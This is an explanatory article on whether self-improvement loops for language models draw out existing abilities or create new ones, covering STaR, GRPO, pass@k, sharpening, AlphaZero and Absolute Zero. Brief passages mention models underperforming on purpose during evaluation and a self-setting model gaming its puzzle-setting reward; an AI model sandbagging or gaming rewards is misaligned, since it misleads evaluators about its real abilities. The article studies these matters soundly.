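# Whether self-improvement loops elicit existing knowledge or create new competence

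## What self-improvement loops do and what is disputed

In a self-improvement loop, an AI model produces outputs, and developers use some signal to select or score them and then train the model on the result, usually over many rounds. Models trained this way often score higher on tests of mathematics, programming and other skills. Researchers disagree about whether the training makes the model more reliable at things it could already do, which is called elicitation, or enables it to do things it couldn't do before, which is called creation. Either could raise the score on an ordinary test with one attempt per question, so such a test can't distinguish them.

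In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a result that fits either interpretation, eliciting existing knowledge or creating new competence. They had Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with roughly seven billion parameters, attempt 2,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and trained it towards the attempts that reached the right answer. On 821 problems not used in training, the share it solved at the first attempt rose from 10.2% to 25.1%. But when they allowed 256 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right, the model solved 69.1% before training and 68.3% after, a difference of about seven problems.

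Someone inclined towards elicitation will look at the 256-attempt figures and conclude that the right answers were in the model all along, and that training only moved them to the front. The obvious reply is that 256 attempts are of little use to a person who can't tell which one is right, and that going from a tenth to a quarter at the first try is what most people mean by learning. Nobody in this exchange has the numbers wrong. The disagreement is largely about how many attempts a model should get before anyone concludes that it lacks an ability. (There is also a gap in the evidence as told so far: two models can solve nearly the same share of problems without solving the same problems.)

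A self-improvement loop can use outside help. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, require only that the loop run without continuous human correction and that each round build on the last. They allow teacher models, reward models and automatic checkers. In the Qwen case, the model did not write the answer key used to grade its attempts.

### Models, sampling and fine-tuning

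A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers y to a prompt x, written P(y|x). Drawing an answer from that distribution is called sampling.

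Two samples from the same prompt will usually differ, and one may be right and the other wrong. A model's ability to solve a problem is therefore measured as a success rate, which can be 90% or one in ten thousand but is almost never exactly zero. Yue and colleagues point out that even drawing tokens at random would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of tries. So a claim about what a model "can" do means little without a stated number of tries.

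The probabilities come from the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Pretraining sets the weights by having the network predict a vast amount of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts them to make chosen outputs more probable. Here, the base model is the model before the loop began. Many researchers use the term only for a model that has had no training beyond pretraining, but a gain from the loop should be judged against the model the loop started from, which may already have had other training. For example, Yue and colleagues started their programming experiments from models that developers had already tuned to follow instructions.

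*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) fine-tunes a model by freezing its original weights and training a small addition to them. It replaces a large weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA, where B has few columns and A has few rows. One such matrix in GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, is 12,288 by 12,288 and holds about 151 million numbers. If B has four columns and A has four rows, together they hold 98,304. Across the whole of GPT-3, the trained part can be as small as 0.01% of the total, and Hu and colleagues found that the results matched or beat those of full fine-tuning. LoRA matters to the dispute because a gain that fits into very few new numbers looks, at least at first sight, more like a change in how the model uses what it already has than like new skill.

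### One round of self-training

The basic loop for language models dates from 2022, when Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, trained GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model, on reasoning it had written itself. They had questions with correct answers but almost no worked reasoning. One round goes like this:

1. The prompt shows the model a handful of worked examples, and the model writes reasoning and an answer for every question in the training set.
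2. The researchers keep the reasoning that ended in the correct answer and throw the rest away.
3. For each question the model got wrong, they put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and ask for reasoning again. If the new reasoning reaches the answer, they keep it and delete the hint, as though the model had managed without.
4. They fine-tune the original model on everything kept.

The fine-tuned model then writes the reasoning for the next round, and the process repeats until scores stop rising. Each round of fine-tuning starts from the original weights, which helps prevent overfitting.

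On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions with five choices each, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 72.5%. That gain somewhat overstates the loop's effect, because GPT-J fine-tuned on the answers alone, without reasoning, reached 60.0%. A fairer measure of what the self-written reasoning added is 12.5 points. Random guessing gets one question in five right, and step 2 keeps lucky guesses along with any bad reasoning that led to them.

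Without step 3, the loop stalls because questions the model never gets right add nothing to the training set. The model can still learn to answer such questions indirectly, as an experiment on addition showed. GPT-J began with under 1% accuracy on two-digit sums and close to zero on longer ones. Without hints, it improved in stages, getting better at sums of one length only after it was good at sums one digit shorter. With hints, its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% in a single round, and after 16 rounds its accuracy over sums of one to five digits was 89.5%. When Zelikman and colleagues later added longer sums to the training, the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, though it had never trained on sums of those lengths.

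The addition result makes it hard to deny that something new happened, but the loop also needed something to start from. Zelikman and colleagues could not start the loop with GPT-2, an older and weaker model, even on arithmetic.

### One update in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Most of the current dispute is about a later kind of loop, which *Tulu 3* (2024) named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Earlier reinforcement learning on language models mostly scored answers with a second network trained to predict human preferences. RLVR replaces that network with an automatic check, such as comparing a final number with the answer key or running a program against test cases. Whatever does the checking is called the verifier, a term that also covers weaker checks, even a model judging its own work.

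The usual training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For one question, the current model writes a group of answers, and the verifier gives each a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then gets an "advantage", which measures how it did against the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

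Suppose the group has 16 answers and four are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update adjusts the weights to make tokens in the right answers more probable and tokens in the wrong answers less probable, in proportion to the advantage. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain by shifting probabilities, and a penalty, which some versions drop, discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy. The updated model then writes the next group of answers.

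When one of 16 answers is right, GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.87 and each wrong answer −0.26, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. When all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, the rewards are identical, so every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal. The GRPO set-up described in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) therefore keeps only samples with a nonzero advantage.

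The best mechanical argument for elicitation is that an update can only strengthen something the model has just written, so the model at that step must already have been able to write it. I would not rely on this argument too heavily for a whole training run, because the model writing the later outputs is no longer the one that training started with.

By step 5,000, a model may occasionally answer a question it couldn't answer at the start, because training on easier questions has raised its chance of success. The loop can then reinforce those correct answers. GPT-J improved at addition in this way.

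The best-known run of this kind is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model. The model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers in all. Its first-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Self-distillation and self-critique

RLVR gives the model one bit of information per answer, and self-distillation is meant to give it more. Developers run two copies of the same model and show one of them, the teacher, extra information such as a reference solution or the error message from a failed program. The other copy, the student, sees only the question and is trained to match the teacher's predictions. STaR used an early form of this idea. Its model writes better reasoning when given the answer as a hint, then trains on that reasoning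 with the hint removed. STaR keeps only the finished text, whereas self-distillation can use the teacher's probabilities for each token.

In self-critique, a model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it. This changes the model's weights only if developers turn it into a training loop, by fine-tuning the model on the revised answers or using its verdicts as rewards. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that almost every new critique-and-revise system ties its criticism to an outside signal, such as running the code or looking up a source. The survey traces this to earlier findings that language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse.

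### Counting attempts

The measure behind the 256-attempt comparison is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct. If a model succeeds on a problem at rate p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, its pass@1 is 1%. The chance that 256 attempts all fail is 0.99^256, or about 0.076, so its pass@256 is about 92%. If training raises the success rate to 50%, pass@1 rises fiftyfold, but pass@256 rises only from 92% to practically 100%.

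Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers estimate pass@k from samples. The standard method comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Draw n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the m correct ones, and compute

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all k-sized selections from the n attempts that contain no correct one. It is tempting to put m/n into the simpler formula instead, but that gives a biased estimate, too low on average. With 10 correct attempts in 1,000, the simpler formula puts pass@100 at 63.4%, and the unbiased one puts it at 65.3%. When k equals n, the estimator for a single problem is just 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 if none did. Averaged over a test set, that is the model's coverage, the share of problems it solved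 at least once.

A model can solve many more problems with more attempts, even without further training. Codex, the OpenAI programming model introduced in the 2021 paper, solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. On one problem printed in the paper, a single sample succeeded 0.5% of the time, which implies about a 39% chance that at least one of 100 samples would succeed (pass@100).

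Averages over a test set also hide how much success rates vary between problems. If untrained Qwen had succeeded at its average rate of 10.2% on every problem, 256 attempts would have solved practically all of them, but it left 31% unsolved. Its successes were therefore concentrated on some problems, while its success rate on others was tiny or perhaps zero. A rise in pass@1 doesn't show which of these two groups the model improved on.

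The 77.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a pass@1 figure, so it can't show whether training elicited existing knowledge or created new competence. DeepSeek's own papers suggest different answers. *DeepSeek-R1* presents unrestricted reinforcement learning as a way to bring out "novel reasoning capabilities", and describes habits such as checking and reconsidering as developing during training. A year earlier, *DeepSeekMath* compared a model before and after GRPO and found that training made the model's most common answer across K attempts correct more often, but didn't improve pass@K. It attributed the gain to promoting correct answers already among the model's top candidates, not to better fundamental capabilities. The two papers used different models and very different amounts of training, so both could be right.

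### Who needs the answer

Forecasters need to know whether loops elicit knowledge or create competence because the answer affects how long gains can continue. If loops only elicit what a model learned in pretraining, gains should flatten as its first-attempt accuracy approaches what the base model reaches in many attempts. A loop that creates competence could keep building on its own results. Evaluators fine-tune models to find out what they can do, including models that may be underperforming on purpose, so they need to know whether fine-tuning revealed an existing ability or created a new one. The answer also helps developers decide whether to use computing power for more pretraining, longer loops, or more attempts per question.

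Judging whether a loop elicited or created a particular ability requires first setting the budget within which the ability counts as already present, and tracing what the loop took in from outside the model. The experiments then give the base model many attempts, examine the tasks it never solved, and measure how little training is enough to produce the gain. Self-distillation and self-critique need separate tests because their training signal comes partly or wholly from the model itself. Experiments on image generators test whether any of this holds outside text.

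## Deciding what counts as existing and what counts as new

A language model gives every string of tokens some chance of appearing, including proofs that nobody has found yet, because softmax, the function that produces its probabilities, never returns exactly zero. The simplest definition, which calls an ability new if the base model had no chance of showing it, would therefore count nothing as new. It would also fail to separate the abilities people could actually get out of the model from those they couldn't.

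In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) propose a more practical standard. They define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can produce in practice with finite budgets for sampling, search and training. They call training elicitation if it makes behaviours in this set more reliable, and creation if it enlarges the set. They offer accessible support as a diagnostic concept with no single correct way to estimate it, so anyone who applies it has to choose the budgets.

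Li and Liu point out that fine-tuning on examples the model could never have written may create an ability, while reinforcement learning that stays close to the base model may only amplify an existing one. The type of training therefore doesn't settle whether an ability is new, though researchers often associate fine-tuning on examples with imitation and reinforcement learning with discovery. By Li and Liu's reasoning, STaR and RLVR are more alike than they look, since both train on answers the model wrote and a check selected.

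### Four regimes

Li and Liu distinguish four situations, which they call regimes, by how hard the behaviour is for the base model to reach.

In demonstration-covered elicitation, the base model already performs a behaviour reliably, such as putting the final answer to a calculation on its own line, and the training data contains plenty of examples of it. Training makes the behaviour more consistent, and the outcome is much the same whether developers use examples or rewards.

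Tail reweighting concerns behaviours that are rare but appear with enough attempts, such as a correct solution to the programming problem that Codex solved 0.5% of the time. Li and Liu warn that people easily mistake tail reweighting for the creation of new competence, because it can produce very large gains on a one-attempt test.

Barrier-crossing discovery involves a chain of unlikely intermediate steps. For example, a fault in a large program might need 20 repairs, each depending on the one before. If the model gets each repair right 30% of the time, it completes the whole chain about once in 29 billion attempts. But if a test after each repair shows whether it worked, and the model can retry, it needs only about 67 repair attempts on average. The model is no better at any one repair, but it can now realistically produce complete solutions for a loop to train on. Li and Liu argue that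 creation through reinforcement learning usually depends on additions like this, such as search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps.

The last regime, unsupported behaviour, covers tasks for which the base model has nothing to build on, such as reciting a 12-digit code that someone picked at random after pretraining ended. Li and Liu define this regime by a probability of zero. But softmax gives every output a nonzero probability, and even a blind guess at the code has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right, so the regime makes more sense as a limiting case.

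The boundaries between these categories are less sharp than their names suggest. Even a success that occurs once in 29 billion attempts is in the far tail of the model's existing output distribution. If a checker confirmed the code digit by digit, the model would find it in at most 120 guesses, but the checker would then really be supplying the code.

### How a reward can make a rare behaviour common

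Li and Liu use a standard formula to show how far reweighting alone can go. Let p₀(y) be the base model's probability of giving answer y to some prompt, q(y) the probability after training, and R(y) the reward for that answer. Training looks for the q that maximises

Σ q(y)·R(y) − β · Σ q(y)·log(q(y)/p₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the trained model matches the base model and grows as the two diverge. The number β sets how heavily that divergence is penalized. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) includes a penalty of this kind in its GRPO objective, also weighted by β.

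The probabilities must add up to 1, and a Lagrange multiplier λ enforces that. Setting the derivative with respect to each q(y) to zero gives

R(y) − β·[log(q(y)/p₀(y)) + 1] − λ = 0

Solving for q(y) gives p₀(y)·exp(R(y)/β) multiplied by a factor that is the same for every answer. Hence

q(y) ∝ p₀(y)·exp(R(y)/β)

So training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. Two answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds, and an answer with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero. For any two answers a and b, the common factor cancels:

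log(q(a)/q(b)) = log(p₀(a)/p₀(b)) + (R(a) − R(b))/β

Suppose the base model uses a correct method with probability 0.001 and a wrong one with probability 0.999. The natural logarithm of 0.001/0.999 is about −6.9, so the correct method becomes more likely than the wrong one once the reward gap divided by β exceeds about 6.9. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, this happens when β falls below about 0.145.

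| Reward gap divided by β | Probability of the correct method |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 5.2% |
| 6 | 28.8% |
| 8 | 74.9% |
| 10 | 95.7% |

Moving from 0 to 4 adds about five percentage points, while moving from 4 to 8 adds about 70. The change looks even more abrupt if testers always take the model's most probable answer, because the score on this problem then jumps from 0 to 1 at about 6.9. Such a jump is weak evidence of a new ability, since the base model would have had a 63% chance of using the correct method at least once in 1,000 attempts.

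The formula gives the best distribution when the reward of every possible answer is known, but a loop learns only the rewards of the answers it samples. A correct answer with a probability of 10^−30 could in theory become the most likely answer at a ratio of about 69, but no loop would ever sample it.

The formula also treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all of them. For example, training GPT-J on short sums changed its answers to longer sums. The formula leaves out this spillover, which is the most plausible way for a loop to get beyond reweighting without outside help. Li and Liu accept that changes in what a model can reach need further explanation, and they apply the reweighting account only to training that stays close to the base model.

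### Knowing a fact, having a skill and tending to use it

A model may know the quadratic formula well enough to write it out when asked, but make so many arithmetic slips that it solves only one equation in five. Another may solve equations reliably when told to use the formula, but guess when a word problem doesn't mention it. The first model lacks a reliable skill, while the second has the skill but tends not to use it unless told to. Training could fix either problem, and either fix would raise the model's score on word problems.

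Separate tests can distinguish a model's knowledge of a formula, its skill in using it, and its tendency to use it unprompted. Asking for the formula in several different wordings tests knowledge. Telling the model to use the formula on new equations and counting the correct solutions tests skill. Setting word problems without any hint and counting how often the model tries to use the formula tests tendency.

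When training makes a model more inclined to do something, that is usually elicitation, since an instruction in the prompt would already have brought out the behaviour. The habits of checking and reconsidering that DeepSeek-AI saw develop in DeepSeek-R1-Zero may be an example, unless the base model couldn't check its work even when told to. An arbitrary fact, like the 12-digit code, has to come from outside the model. Skills are hard to classify because a model can be fairly good at every step of a procedure but almost never complete it, as with the 20 repairs.

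### New to the model and new to the world

An ability can be new to a model even when its results are already known to others, as with GPT-J's ability to add. A model can also use an ability it already had to produce results new to everyone, as happened on a large scale in October 2026.

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open problems in mathematics. Dent (2026) writes in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that 63% of the 372 results were full solutions and another 27% covered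 special cases. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs.

The most striking result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that none of the zeros has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a narrowing sliver of that region. Human experts have since worked through the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). OpenAI's standard procedure did not produce this result, so the three-hour average doesn't indicate how long this one took.

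These theorems were new to the world. But prompting a model doesn't change its weights, so a proof it wrote when prompted was already within its accessible support, given a few hours of computing. If OpenAI now trained the same model until it produced that proof immediately, the gain would count as elicitation, even though no human knew the proof a few months earlier.

If nobody had written a proof down, the model can't have memorised it. But finding out whether training created the competence to find the proof would require giving the same problems to an earlier version of the model, which outsiders can't do. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the model's training, the procedure or the failure rate. The figure of 4,000 problems gives some information about the failure rate, but none about the training or the procedure.

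Another argument for elicitation is that the proofs were built from known parts. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks, and two papers that use it, in the solutions to two very different problems. Leech and colleagues note that the stated contribution of the zeta-function manuscript is to make two existing methods compatible. Before October, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* described even the most impressive AI contributions to mathematics as applications of known techniques.

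This argument would make most human mathematics mere elicitation too, since mathematicians also use known parts. Knowing the parts does not guarantee being able to combine them. Sauer called the two solutions "deeply creative", and repeated the common wisdom that mathematicians themselves have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects mathematicians who come to understand the papers' "clever new ideas" to do all sorts of new things with them.

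### When the verdict changes

Li and Liu say that what a model can reach depends on the choice of base model, the sampling method, the criteria for success and the amount of computing allowed. The same gain can therefore count as elicitation under one set of choices and creation under another.

Whether a behaviour counts as new depends partly on how many samples the tester draws. A tester who stops at ten attempts will probably miss a behaviour that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and call it new when it appears after training. The loop may have drawn far more samples than the tester. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 5.3 million answers in training, so a general habit that started out in one answer in 100,000 would have appeared about 53 times even if training never made it more common. A test with 256 attempts would almost certainly miss it.

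The prompt matters as well, because a model that fails on a bare question may succeed when told to check its work. In that case, training has mainly removed the need for the instruction. Prompts can also reveal too much. STaR's hints contained the correct answer, so reaching that answer with a hint doesn't show that GPT-J could have solved the question alone. It seems fair for a prompt to include advice on how to work but not the solution. A worked example that closely resembles the test question is harder to classify.

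The choice of base model causes the most trouble. First Proof is a set of ten research-level mathematics problems whose authors already had solutions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that later checkpoints (saved versions) of one model still in training solved more of the problems. If a self-improvement loop then made the model solve one of those additional problems reliably, the loop might count as creating competence if the base model is an early checkpoint, but as eliciting it if the base model is a late one.

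Whether a competence counts as new can also depend on the baseline within a single loop. GPT-J's training on addition looks like elicitation when each round is compared with the one before, but like creation when the final model is compared with the original.

### One scale or two categories

All this makes a good case for treating the distinction as a matter of degree. Success rates are continuous, so any cut-off will put two nearly identical gains on opposite sides. Reporting how far the rate moved would be more informative. Raising it from one in 1,000 to one in two means doubling the odds about ten times, a shift of about 10 bits. Starting from one in a trillion, it takes about 40 bits. Researchers have developed other graded measures, such as excess description length, which counts the bits of generalisable information that training added to the model. The theory of sharpening studies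 how far a model can improve by concentrating probability on good answers it already gives.

The case for keeping two categories is that a loop behaves differently when successes are too rare to find. Under GRPO, a group of answers that are all wrong provides no signal, but a success rate of one in 1,000 still gives the loop something to reinforce fairly often. At one in a trillion, developers would need nearly 190,000 times as many answers as DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated in training to expect one success. More sampling won't help in practice, so they need easier problems that build towards the hard one, a better search method or new information. People deciding how to test a model also often need a yes-or-no answer about whether someone with a certain budget could get a dangerous ability out of it.

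The difference between existing and new competence is a matter of degree, but the labels "existing" and "new" are still useful if readers know the cutoff between them. If researchers have measured the base model's success rate, they should report it alongside the label.

A claim that a loop elicited or created an ability therefore has to state four things:

- The base: the exact checkpoint from which the loop started, including any earlier fine-tuning.
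- The budget: how many attempts the base model got and how long each could be, with what prompts, sampling settings and tools.
- The verifier: what counted as success. A check of the final answer can pass a lucky guess that a proof checker would reject.
- The task set: which problems the claim covers, and whether the loop trained on any of them.

Yue and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B as the base, a budget of 256 attempts per problem, comparison with the answer key as the verifier, and 821 olympiad-style problems kept out of training as the task set. The loop did not raise the model's coverage with that budget, but it did with a budget of one attempt.

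## Tracing what enters the loop from outside the model

A loop can look self-contained even when much of what the model learns comes from elsewhere. In STaR and the Qwen run, the problems and the correct answers came from outside the model. Other loops use a program interpreter, a stronger model that filters the training data, or a researcher who decides which of several checkpoints to keep. Checking a claimed gain starts with listing all of these outside inputs, because any of them could be the source of a new ability.

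Some inputs carry more information than they seem to. At one bit each, the verdicts on DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers could have carried up to 5.3 million bits, compared with about 40 bits in the 12-digit code discussed earlier. Choosing one checkpoint out of eight adds at most three bits, which is too little to teach a skill, but choosing it by test score will make the loop look better than it is.

### What a closed loop can and cannot add

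Suppose nothing enters the loop except random numbers. Let W stand for the facts about the world, M₀ for the base model and M₁ for the trained model. M₁ is then a function of M₀ and some random numbers that have nothing to do with W. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, gives

I(M₁; W) ≤ I(M₀; W)

where I(A; B), the mutual information, measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. So the trained model can't hold more information about the world than the base model did. No amount of practice in such a loop would, on average, improve its chance of guessing the 12-digit code.

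This argument is correct, but it implies less about competence than it seems to, because the inequality counts information as present even if extracting it would take more than a lifetime of computing. For example, the product of two large primes determines both primes, so by this measure anyone who has the product already has the factors. Likewise, the axioms of arithmetic contain every theorem that follows from them. A model that works out a proof and then trains on it has learned no new fact about the world, but it may now be able to do something it couldn't do before within its old budget, which counts as creating competence under the definition used here.

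*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of the structure that a learner with limited computing could extract from data. Among all programs that run within a time limit, the measure uses the one that minimises the length of the program plus the number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The length of that program is the data's "epiplexity", and the remaining bits are what looks random to such a learner.

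Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, in which each cell in a row is on or off and updates according to its own state and its two neighbours'. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits specify any of them. They ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15, the models soon learned everything they could. With rule 30, they made no progress. With rule 54, they kept improving as training went on, and the measured epiplexity was high. Although eight bits specify rule 54, running it produced data with much more structure to learn.

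Epiplexity measures how much structure data contains, but that structure may not help with any particular task. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that it can help. The system it describes searches for computer programs whose output makes useful training data, and neither the generator nor the learner trains on natural data. The learner's prediction error on several natural datasets still fell predictably as compute increased. It can't have learned particular facts this way, but it apparently picked up general patterns that natural data shares.

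### Sharpening: the model as its own judge

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, developed a theory of loops in which the model is the only judge of its answers. Language models are often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one, and Huang and colleagues call training that tries to close this gap "sharpening". Their theorems use a simple measure of answer quality, the probability that the base model assigns to the complete answer.

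A model can learn from its own probabilities because its most probable answer can be hard to find, even though its weights determine that answer. Suppose a model starts its answer with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. After A it chooses evenly among three endings, so each of those answers has a probability of 20%. After B it gives one ending 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, starts with A and misses the most probable answer. For long answers, finding the most probable one is NP-hard in the worst case, while computing the probability of a given answer is easy.

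The basic method has three steps:

1. Sample N answers to each prompt from the base model.
2. Keep the one to which the base model assigns the highest probability.
3. Fine-tune the model on the answers kept.

A single answer from the trained model should then be about as good as the best of N answers from the model before training, because training has stored the result of a compute-intensive search in the weights.

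The number of samples needed depends on how often the base model produces its favourite answer. If p*(x) is the probability of that answer to prompt x, the coverage coefficient is the average of 1/p*(x) over all prompts. (This differs from coverage in the sense of problems solved at least once.) A few hard prompts can dominate this average. If the favourite has a probability of 10% on 99 prompts and one in a million on the hundredth, the coefficient is about 10,010, almost all of it from the hundredth prompt.

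Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to this coefficient. They also prove that the three-step method comes close to that minimum. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for exploring unfamiliar answers can sometimes need far fewer samples, because it exploits regularities in how the model assigns probabilities. In their clearest example the saving is exponential, though the model is much simpler than a modern language model. So in principle, a loop with no outside judge could reach an answer that repeated sampling would practically never find.

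None of these theorems proves that the answer a model favours is correct. If the base model strongly favours a wrong answer, sharpening makes it give that answer more reliably. Experiments have to determine whether the answers a model favours tend to be right.

Huang and colleagues first tried choosing the most probable of 50 answers, without any training. This beat sampling a single answer for every combination of model and task they tried, and on every task it beat greedy decoding for at least one model. Sometimes drawing more answers made the results worse, either because a weak model's probabilities poorly predicted which answers were correct or because the most probable answers were short ones that skipped the reasoning.

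They then fine-tuned on the chosen answers. Relative to greedy decoding, the accuracy of Phi3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, rose by 19.2% on a set of competition mathematics problems, 12.5% on true-or-false logic questions, and only 1.8% on school arithmetic. Mistral-7B improved by 8.9% (±5.6 points) on the competition problems.

No correct answers entered the training data, so the experiment does show that training can store the result of self-judged search. The experiment as a whole was less isolated. The prompts came from existing datasets, and the researchers picked combinations of model and task on which choosing among 50 answers had already worked well. They also tried several training settings and reported the best checkpoint from each run. The gains look like elicitation in any case, since the base models almost always gave at least one correct answer in 50 attempts. (On true-or-false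 questions, 50 guesses would be enough for that.)

### AlphaZero: new skill from rules alone

The best evidence that a loop can create competence comes from board games. DeepMind's original AlphaGo learned Go partly from databases of human games. Its successors, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, learned only by playing against themselves. AlphaZero learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

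AlphaZero's network starts with random weights. In each position, the program uses the network to guide a search through possible continuations, which usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone. The program then trains the network to match the moves the search selected and to predict who won the game. The improved network guides the next search to better moves. As in sharpening, training stores the result of a search, but here the rules of the game determine whether that result was good.

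The rules, the verdict on who won, the search procedure, the board encoding and a great deal of computing all came from outside the network, but no human games did. Go is the same when the board is rotated or reflected, and a programmer can build that fact into the training. AlphaZero did not use this symmetry, yet *Learning to Play* (2026) still ranks it slightly above AlphaGo Zero.

*Learning to Play* also ranks AlphaZero above the strongest conventional programs in chess and shogi. Faster search can't explain this, because AlphaZero evaluated 80,000 chess positions a second and its opponent Stockfish evaluated 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero must therefore have been much better at choosing which positions to examine, an ability its initial random network lacked. Sampling any realistic number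 of moves from that network would not have produced expert play, so this counts as creation.

The information argument still holds, because the rules of chess already determine the best move in every position. The loop added the computation needed to work out some of those moves. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, but the insights AlphaZero extracts from them take up megabytes of weights.

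### Absolute Zero: self-set tasks for a language model

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built a similar loop for language models. One model both sets and solves programming puzzles, which involve predicting a program's output from its input, finding an input that gives a certain output, or writing a program that fits several examples. A Python interpreter runs the programs and checks the answers. The model earns a reward for solving puzzles and for setting ones it solves only some of the time. The reward for setting a puzzle is 1 − s, where s is the model's average success rate on it, or zero if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.

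| Input | AlphaZero | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Random weights | A pretrained language model |
| Problems | Positions from its own games | Puzzles it writes itself, in three formats that people designed |
| Verdicts | The rules of the game | A Python interpreter |
| Search during training | Look-ahead guided by the network | Repeated attempts only |
| Other human choices | Board encoding, search procedure | Prompts, reward formulas, one example program, a list of banned packages, a check that programs give the same output twice |

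The example program only returned its input, and Zhao and colleagues say the loop could have started without it. The "zero" in the name fairly describes the loop, which used no human-written problems or answers. But the starting model had already been trained on a vast amount of human text and code, which is by far the largest outside input in the table.

Training raised the average score of a version of Qwen2.5-7B specialised for programming from 23.9 to 39.1 on six mathematics tests, and from 56.6 to 61.6 on three programming tests. The trained model beat earlier models of the same size that had learned from thousands of human-written problems. The improvement in mathematics is striking because the training puzzles were all about code.

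Zhao and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, using the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. The full loop raised the model's overall score from 39.8 to 46.8. When they trained it only to solve puzzles, not set them, it still reached 45.4, or 80% of the gain. With only the output-prediction format, it reached 43.3. The variety of formats that people had designed therefore mattered more than the model's learning to set better puzzles.

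All these scores come from one attempt per question, so they don't show whether the loop created new competence. One comparison suggests that much of the gain was elicitation. Qwen's developers had tuned the same base model to follow instructions, and that version scored 46.7 overall, almost the same as Absolute Zero. This isn't proof, because their tuning used human data and may also have taught the model new things, but it does show that an untuned base model is an easy baseline to beat.

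### Why the result from games may not carry over

The rules of chess specify the game completely, so a program that can apply them has everything it needs to work out good play. Most tasks people give language models aren't fully specified this way. A model can use a Python interpreter to check what a program prints, but not to find out which drug lowers blood pressure.

Self-play in a two-player game also keeps the difficulty about right automatically, because the opponent improves along with the player. A language model that sets its own problems has no such opponent, so it needs a reward for setting useful problems, and it can learn to earn that reward with problems that are awkward but not useful.

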